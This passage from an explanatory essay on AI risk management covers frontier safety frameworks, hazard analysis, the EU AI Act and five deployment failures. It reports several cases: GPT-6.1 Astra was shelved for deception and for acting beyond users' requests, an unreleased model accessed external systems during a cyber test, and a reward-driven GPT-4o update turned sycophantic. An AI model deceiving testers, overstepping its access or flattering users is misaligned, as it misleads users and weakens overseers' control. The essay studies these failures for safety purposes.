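A safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, then organises the results. The main claim is that the feature is acceptably safe on divided highways. The supporting claims are that the team has looked for hazards systematically, that each hazard meets its target, and that someone will watch for new hazards after the launch. The 6,000 roadworks are evidence for one small claim. A sceptical reader can question a specific part of the argument, for instance by asking how anyone knows that only one wrong activation in 1,000 injures someone.

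Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate the procedure without reporting a measured risk, so their example can't show that the new requirement made a car safer. The low rating also depends on the driver being ready to take over, although the feature encourages drivers to relax. In a driverless car nobody can take over, so the same hazard would get the worst controllability score. Under the paper's rating table, that would raise the rating by one level unless the situation is very rare, for example from quality management to A if it is uncommon, or from B to C if it is frequent.

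### From a threat to a safeguard at OpenAI

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, have no fixed set of operating conditions to test in. In their safety frameworks, they start from a few catastrophic threats and assess whether a model is capable enough to make them possible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches a "High" threshold before releasing it. For a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards.

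In 2026 a model called Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's announcements show how the stages fit together.

**The threat.** People could use a model to break into important computer systems without needing a team of skilled hackers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, describes a model at this threshold as one that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

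On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that internal evaluations and expert assessments could not rule out that Astra had this level of ability. After more evaluations, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received.

OpenAI required stronger protection against misuse, and work on monitoring the model and on its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra that month.

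OpenAI also changed how it develops models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), in August the company tightened network access, permissions and the isolation of its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and began to revise its framework. An unreleased model had just accessed external systems during an internal cyber test, and this incident may have prompted the changes at least as much as the threshold did.

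The threshold is far more specific than "prevent harm", because testers can run a model against well-defended systems and see whether it gets in. They could still disagree about how many systems count as "many". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. A model reached the Critical threshold the following year, which makes the question about safeguards more pressing.

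Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that developers mostly measure capabilities, which are sources of risk, rather than estimating the risk itself. To estimate a risk, a developer also has to know who would attack, what they would attack and how much damage would follow. As an invented example, suppose 200 groups a year try to break into hospital networks, and an AI model would raise the number that succeed from 2 (1%) to 20 (10%).

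| Situation | Groups able to use the model | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't exist | 0 | 2 |
| The model has safeguards that stop 90% of the groups | 20 | 3.8 |
| The model has no safeguards | 200 | 20 |

A capability test would give the same result for the last two rows, even though one has five times as many attacks as the other. OpenAI does write that it considers how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place. To do this, someone has to estimate the 90% figure and decide whether nearly two extra attacks a year are acceptable.

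### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without asking for further directions. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

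The decision seems to have rested on a broader standard of behaviour rather than a risk threshold. Jain cited deception and overstepping, which are kinds of behaviour, not capabilities such as being able to hack a well-protected system. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had also reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had released it with safeguards, so reaching that threshold would not by itself have ruled out a release. The two standards overlap, however, because OpenAI treats alignment and monitoring as part of its protection for a Critical model, and a model that deceives its testers is harder to monitor.

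The standard OpenAI applied in cancelling the model resembles a principle. An AI that acts without checking back violates human oversight, one of the European expert group's seven requirements, and most people would object to deception without consulting a threat model. But OpenAI's researchers had tests that could reveal the behaviour, and the company was willing to act on the results. It gave up a good deal by doing so. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the model as an expected major improvement at handling tasks without human help. Google's lending committee had likewise turned down business because of a loosely defined value. Unless OpenAI publishes how much deception it will tolerate, outsiders can't tell whether it applied a fixed rule or made a judgement about this one model.

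### What safety engineers find missing

Some safety engineers think that the frontier frameworks skip most of what their own profession does. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, set out eight steps that engineers follow for a critical system such as an autopilot:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the ways sensors fail.
2. State what the system must do, such as keep the aircraft at a given altitude.
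3. Analyse the hazards, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates and layers of defence.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard, including those that the safety measures create.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build the system and verify that it meets the safety requirements.
8. Make the overall argument for safety in an assurance case.

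Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis, the check on the requirements and the assurance case the most important steps and the most likely to go wrong. They say no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the software, and they trace the accidents to requirements that did not cover every hazard. In the crashes linked to the Boeing 737's MCAS software, for example, the engineers had not addressed the hazard of a single faulty sensor. This agrees with Leveson's earlier finding that serious software accidents mostly begin with flawed requirements.

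None of the company or national AI frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined in 2024 discussed how to surround an unreliable component with others that compensate for it. The frameworks relied on weak tests such as red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and on retraining the model when it did. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this approach to a fox guarding a henhouse. Even the more rigorous "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal, from a group of researchers, explicitly covers only the environment, the safety requirements and verification.

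They recommend guards, which are separate, simpler programs that check what the AI does. The hospital could write a guard that looks for phrases such as "chest pain" and alerts a nurse regardless of the language model's output. It would miss a patient who writes "an elephant is sitting on me". But engineers can understand exactly how it works, and its failures would differ from the model's.

A year later, in the position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further and tell developers to stop trying to align opaque models. They want engineers to treat the AI as an untrusted part and make the whole system safe around it. This suits a car or a hospital chatbot, where the purpose is known. They concede that it is hard to specify a correct result for a general assistant that writes programs and answers letters. Without that specification,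 a guard can't check whether the assistant's output is correct.

A frontier developer could reply that the first five steps are impossible for a model with thousands of unknown uses. Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this, and suggest doing all eight steps for a few representative applications. A developer could also point out that practice has changed since 2024. OpenAI's limits on network access and permissions in August 2026 were controls outside the model, roughly what Bloomfield and Rushby had asked for.

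They also wanted policymakers to worry less about extreme future threats and more about systems "only a little more powerful" than those of 2025. That advice dated quickly, because eleven months later OpenAI judged that Astra could work out attacks on many well-protected systems by itself. But the advice to put defences around a model matters more if the model is very capable, because one failure does more damage.

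### Guarantees and probabilities in five industries

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, compared how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations manage risk. All five industries combine two kinds of evidence. Engineers look for a deterministic guarantee that unacceptable events cannot happen under stated conditions, and they estimate probabilities for all other events.

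Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. That argument is much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. The hospital could get a small guarantee of the same kind by never connecting its chatbot to the software that dispenses drugs, so that nothing the chatbot writes can change a dose. For missed emergencies, the hospital has only probabilities, such as 3 in 100.

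Frontier developers can offer few safety guarantees because they train their models instead of designing them part by part, and can't fully explain how the models work. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI that can be proved safe. They suggest that, in the meantime, developers estimate risks from detailed scenarios, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance.

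They leave the choice of those limits to policymakers. Bloomfield and Rushby also call the tolerability of risk a social and political issue, and mention a judgement that people tolerate deaths caused by driverless cars 100 times less than deaths caused by human drivers. An engineer couldn't have calculated that figure from the cars. So these advocates of risk analysis agree with the defenders of principles that engineering alone can't settle which losses matter and how much.

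### PHASE, a hazard analysis for AI

STPA teams have to name the losses first, and the published guidance mostly covers systems such as aircraft and power stations, where people largely agree on what counts as a loss. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and turned what they learned into guidelines called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

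| System | How the analysts learned about it | One problem they identified |
|---|---|---|
| Software that warns of late-onset sepsis in premature babies in the Netherlands | One meeting with its developers, and a published paper | A doctor misunderstands the alarm and makes the wrong diagnosis |
| Software that sets insulin doses automatically, under development in Canada | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months | The pump doesn't release enough insulin |
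| Image generators that artists use to plan videos | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | Developers set a safety filter too loosely, and harmful images get through |

The later steps of STPA, in which analysts look for unsafe actions and their causes, needed few changes. The analysts did add one kind of cause, in which a model's abilities change after an update and outgrow the safeguards. For example, if the hospital replaced the language model behind its chatbot, the follow-up question might no longer work as it had in tests.

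The first two steps needed more work. An analyst normally decides whether each part of a system gives commands or receives them, but AI can do either. The sepsis software gives advice when doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital makes them follow every alarm, the software is in effect giving commands. The analyst then has to change the diagram, even though the software is the same.

The analysts found some hazards only because they looked at people and software together. Even if an audit found the sepsis software's accuracy acceptable, a baby could still die because a doctor trusted an imperfect alarm too much. The European expert group's questionnaire also covers human oversight, but an STPA diagram connects this doctor to this alarm and shows who could fix the problem.

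In their guidelines, Rismani and colleagues tell analysts to draw values from regulations, the people affected and lists of social harms, and to finish with no more than ten losses. Their worked example is COMPAS, software that predicts for courts whether a defendant will reoffend. They list four losses: the maker's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility and privacy. Public safety isn't among them, although someone could get hurt if the software rated a dangerous person as harmless. The researchers accept that no procedure can force analysts to think of everything. They argue that a written list at least makes an omission visible so that others can challenge it, and the omission of public safety is visible here.

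The three cases are encouraging but limited evidence that PHASE works. The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against earlier research and with experts. Students on a graduate course and workshop participants also tried the guidelines, and the researchers used their comments to improve the text. None of this measures what share of the real hazards an analyst would find, and the paper doesn't report that developers changed any of the three systems as a result. It warns that the analysis takes expertise and time, and that a company without a safety culture is unlikely to provide either.

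### Risk management as a legal duty in Europe

Companies have so far been able to decide for themselves whether to spend that time, but the EU's AI Act takes the decision away from providers of high-risk systems. As Irigoyen and colleagues describe the Act, it sorts AI into four classes:

- unacceptable risk, which the Act bans, such as social scoring;
- high risk, such as medical diagnostics, hiring and credit, where providers have extensive duties;
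- limited risk, such as ordinary chatbots, where providers must tell people that they are dealing with a machine;
- minimal risk, such as spam filters, with few duties or none.

The ban on social scoring restores one of the red lines that the expert group had removed from its guidelines. Although it is a chatbot, the hospital's system would probably count as high risk because it helps decide who receives urgent care.

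Several duties for high-risk systems closely match the expert group's seven requirements, including transparency, human oversight and good data governance. Article 9 adds a documented risk management system. The provider must describe the AI system, identify its risks, and estimate those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce the risks through design, controls, information and training for users, and test the result. The system must pass a formal assessment against these requirements before it goes on the market.

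The provider must also keep managing the risks for as long as the system is in use. This requirement is meant to prevent the "done-once-and-forget" assessments that Lu and colleagues found among Australian scientists. If the hospital changes how many nurses read alerts, the previous year's analysis may be worthless, and the provider would have to find out about the change.

Article 9 thus requires structured risk analysis but does not prescribe a method. Irigoyen and colleagues say the required assessments are difficult because AI risks are abstract and depend on the scale and setting of use. Providers can also dispute which misuse is "reasonably foreseeable". Phishing clearly is, but a provider could claim that nobody would have predicted that a harmless-looking phrase would switch off the chatbot's alerts. The provider's duty to keep looking for risks is more useful against such an attack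 than its duty to foresee it.

Canada gives its officials less freedom. Since 2019, federal officials who automate decisions about people have had to complete a questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about ways to reduce it. Their answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels, each with its own required safeguards. The lowest level requires basic documentation, while the highest, for decisions such as parole, requires outside review, explanations in plain language and a human who can override the system. Officials know exactly what they have to do, but a risk that none of the questions covers won't affect the score.

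The European law is already influencing frontier developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices for the models that the Act covers. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework, partly because the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently and only the new one depends on legal thresholds for computing power.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, have not started yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

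## What failures of deployed systems show about each approach

Until the AI Act's duties apply, accident reports are one of the few ways to see what a compulsory risk analysis might have prevented. The five failures below have detailed public accounts, mostly from investigators, regulators or the companies themselves. For each, we can ask whether a rule or principle already prohibited the outcome, whether anyone knew of the danger, whether a standard method could have found it, and what stopped it.

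| Failure | Relevant rule or guidance at the time | Who already knew of the danger | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay posts racist messages, 2016 | Few AI principles existed | Disputed | Microsoft withdrew the chatbot |
| An Uber test car kills a pedestrian, 2018 | Uber's ban on phones at the wheel | The staff who trained Uber's operators | Nothing |
| A Cruise car drags a pedestrian, 2023 | Federal guidance on what a car does after a crash | Disputed | A check on the car's wheel speeds |
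| An update makes ChatGPT flatter its users, 2025 | OpenAI's written guidance against flattery | OpenAI staff | Monitoring and users' complaints |
| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses, 2025–26 | Traffic law | Waymo and its regulator | Unclear |

### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 as an experiment in conversation, aimed at teenagers. Motherboard reported that in less than 24 hours it was posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, after users had deliberately provoked it. Microsoft had tested Tay before the release, but not against the abuse that occurred. Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, apologised and mentioned XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China that had never been subjected to such abuse.

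Most published AI principles are more recent than Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Having them earlier would probably have made no difference, because people at Microsoft already knew that a chatbot shouldn't praise Hitler.

People disagree about whether Tay's failure came from overlooking a well-known threat. Motherboard complained that Microsoft had missed Twitter's reputation for abusive language, which would make abuse a known threat that Microsoft overlooked. If the threat was instead the particular way users manipulated Tay, an analyst could at most have derived it from a description of the system. Using STRIDE, the analyst could have asked about tampering and treated users' messages as a way to change what the chatbot would say next.

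XiaoIce's good record was weak evidence of how a chatbot would do on Twitter, because it came from different users on a different network. A written list of assumptions might have helped, since the assumption that people on Twitter will behave like XiaoIce's users looks doubtful once it is written down.

### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but was streaming a television show on a phone. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

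The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing. It predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the lane she was in.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because they worried that the car would brake violently for false alarms. They relied on the operator to act during that second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

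Uber's designers had not built the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crossing, although the company's trainers taught operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that people crossing between junctions "should be an anticipated safety risk" in a city. Jaywalking counts as an overlooked hazard even without hindsight, because the training came before the crash. A hazard analysis that included a trainer could have identified it.

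An STPA team could have found before the crash that the car had no working safeguard. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left one person as the last protection, and psychologists had known for decades that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. If the team had asked when failing to brake would be dangerous, it could have identified the case where the software leaves braking to an operator who has come to rely on the software.

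The Uber case only partly supports critics of principles. The unit that ran the tests had a list of core values but no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. However, it also had a specific ban on using phones while driving, and a camera in each car that pointed at the operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the videos. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the ban and dismissed nine of them. The ban was clear and carried a real penalty, but operators had little chance of being caught.

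The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber later restored the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking, and changed its software to account for jaywalkers. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which accident they had to prevent, so it doesn't show whether the changes would prevent other kinds.

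### Cruise's driverless car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started pulling over, and dragged her some 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not classify its position as a place to stop because of an error in its map.

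Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian in such an accident, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024) replies in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. Considering the collision and the dragging separately makes the disagreement easier to judge.

The car had to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when the woman landed in its lane, to avoid the collision by braking alone. It started 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points out that the software had predicted paths for the other car and the woman that were consistent with a collision almost two seconds before the other car hit her. The software did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide, so the car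 did not slow down. A team could have derived this hazard, but it is understandable that nobody did.

The dragging was much easier to derive because the team didn't have to imagine the other car. They only had to ask when it would be unsafe to pull over after a collision, and one answer is when somebody may be under the vehicle. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

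A general instruction to be safe would not have prevented this, since pulling over was meant to be safe. Federal guidance from 2017 listed twelve areas of safety for developers to address, including the car's behaviour after a crash and the "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that a car should reach when it can't continue. The Cruise car was pulling over to reach such a condition when it dragged the woman. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. If so, the engineers faced a conflict between clearing the road and protecting people near the car, and the software moved the car without having located the woman. A remote assistant connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. A rule that the car must wait for an assistant after any collision would have blocked traffic for a few seconds.

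The car stopped because the person underneath made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never detected that the car was dragging anybody, so the wheel check is an example of a control that limits harm from a situation nobody has described. The car stopped too late to prevent a severe injury.

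Cruise's behaviour afterwards was a different kind of failure. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a bad internet connection, but said nothing about the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the federal regulator. California suspended the company's permits three weeks after the accident.

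Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations of "accountability and transparency", but found no proof that anyone meant to mislead regulators. However, Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that it reported nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise as favourably as possible.

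This part of the case favours the defenders of principles, because an analyst who counted only injuries as losses would not have considered what Cruise told its regulators. Almost every list of principles includes accountability and transparency, and both apply here without much interpretation. But Cruise's leaders also had legal duties to report accidents, and they still did not mention the dragging.

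### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The version OpenAI linked to afterwards is dated 11 April, two weeks before the release. This guidance was far more specific than "prevent harm", and OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that none of the company's pre-launch tests measured it.

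The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that malicious users might cause. No attacker was involved here, and the people at risk were ordinary users who liked the answers. A team that lists only threats from attackers will tend to miss this kind of hazard, however complete its list.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company then tried the updated model on a small group of users and measured, among other things, how often they gave a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please people was likely to do well on that test. Anyone who compared the training signal with the test could have worked out this flaw.

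Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who know the Model Spec well and whose job is partly to judge whether a model follows it, said that the model "felt" slightly off. Their unease gives some support to the claim that people who have absorbed a principle can notice a problem that no test covers. The support is limited because several testers were concerned about tone and style, and none had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's managers gave more weight to good figures from users than to the testers' unease.

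OpenAI concedes that it overlooked this danger. The company wrote, "Stating our goals isn't enough on its own", and promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even without precise measurements. It seems to have kept the second promise in 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of deception, so at least one failure led to a principle that was better enforced.

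### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights to let children on or off. Waymo's driverless cars have repeatedly failed to do so. On 6 November 2026, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into 2,895 of them, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

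NHTSA began looking into Waymo in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped school bus. Waymo told the regulator that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall the next month. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA now finds that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November.

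The hazard was well known. Traffic law specifies what a driver must do, which no AI principle does. Even in 2018, Uber's test operators had a tablet for noting events of interest on the road, and the NTSB gives a stopped school bus as an example. The hazard was also on Waymo's list after the recall. Waymo had identified the danger, designed a control and installed it, so the case doesn't fit any of the three reasons for a missing threat. Whether the control worked is still an open question.

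The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix doesn't prove that the fix failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo's cars illegally passed 10 buses in 20 million kilometres before the update and 15 in 60 million kilometres after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the update, even though the rate had halved. People may also have reported more incidents once the problem was in the news. The new query, which is not a finding against the company, is meant to establish whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

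But even half the old rate may be too high when children are crossing the road. A sensible test would count encounters with stopped buses rather than kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that its cars fail to stop for no more than one bus in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, according to the earlier formula for test distance. Many of these would have to be staged or simulated. Engineers can do this calculation only after somebody has decided that one failure in 10,000 is acceptable.

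People outside Waymo found much of the evidence. Schools in Austin recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles and schools in Atlanta reported six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citation over a school bus since March 2026. Its recall filing listed no collisions, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query* (The Machine Record).

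### What incident records leave out

None of the five failures was clearly impossible to describe beforehand. This is weaker evidence for risk analysis than it looks, because once investigators have explained an accident, almost any hazard seems like one that analysis could have identified. The fairest check is to look for a relevant document or practice from before the accident. Uber's jaywalker training and OpenAI's guidance on sycophancy pass this check. For Cruise, the earlier document is a federal list that included behaviour after a crash as a topic but didn't mention a person under the car.

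That list also shows how easily a researcher could overstate what a risk list covers. Its twelve areas included detecting and responding to objects, behaviour after a crash, and compliance with traffic law. A researcher who matched accidents to topics would therefore conclude that the list covered all three car cases, while one who looked for the specific scenarios might conclude that it covered none. The NTSB criticised the guidance for giving developers little specific information on how to achieve its goals. Sending the regulator a safety self-assessment was also voluntary, and by late 2019 only 16 developers had done so, although 62 had permits to test automated cars in California.

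Larger collections of incidents would reduce the influence of any one case, but they would be biased in another way because they omit harms that somebody prevented. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an industry faces 1,000 possible accidents and its standard hazard list includes 800 of them.

| | Listed accidents that happen | Unlisted accidents that happen | Share of recorded accidents on the list |
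|---|---|---|---|
| Companies ignore the list | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Companies use it and prevent 90% of the listed accidents | 80 | 200 | 29% |

In the first row, the list has prevented no accidents but appears to cover nearly everything that went wrong. In the second row it has prevented 720, yet a researcher who studied only the records would find that it missed most of what went wrong. The same bias affects assessments of principles. If a review committee stops a discriminatory lending system before launch, as Google's did, there is no incident to count.

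The records can also be wrong about the accidents they do contain. Anyone who classified the Cruise accident from the company's first two reports to the federal regulator would have recorded a collision caused by a human driver and missed the part the car's designers could most easily have prevented.
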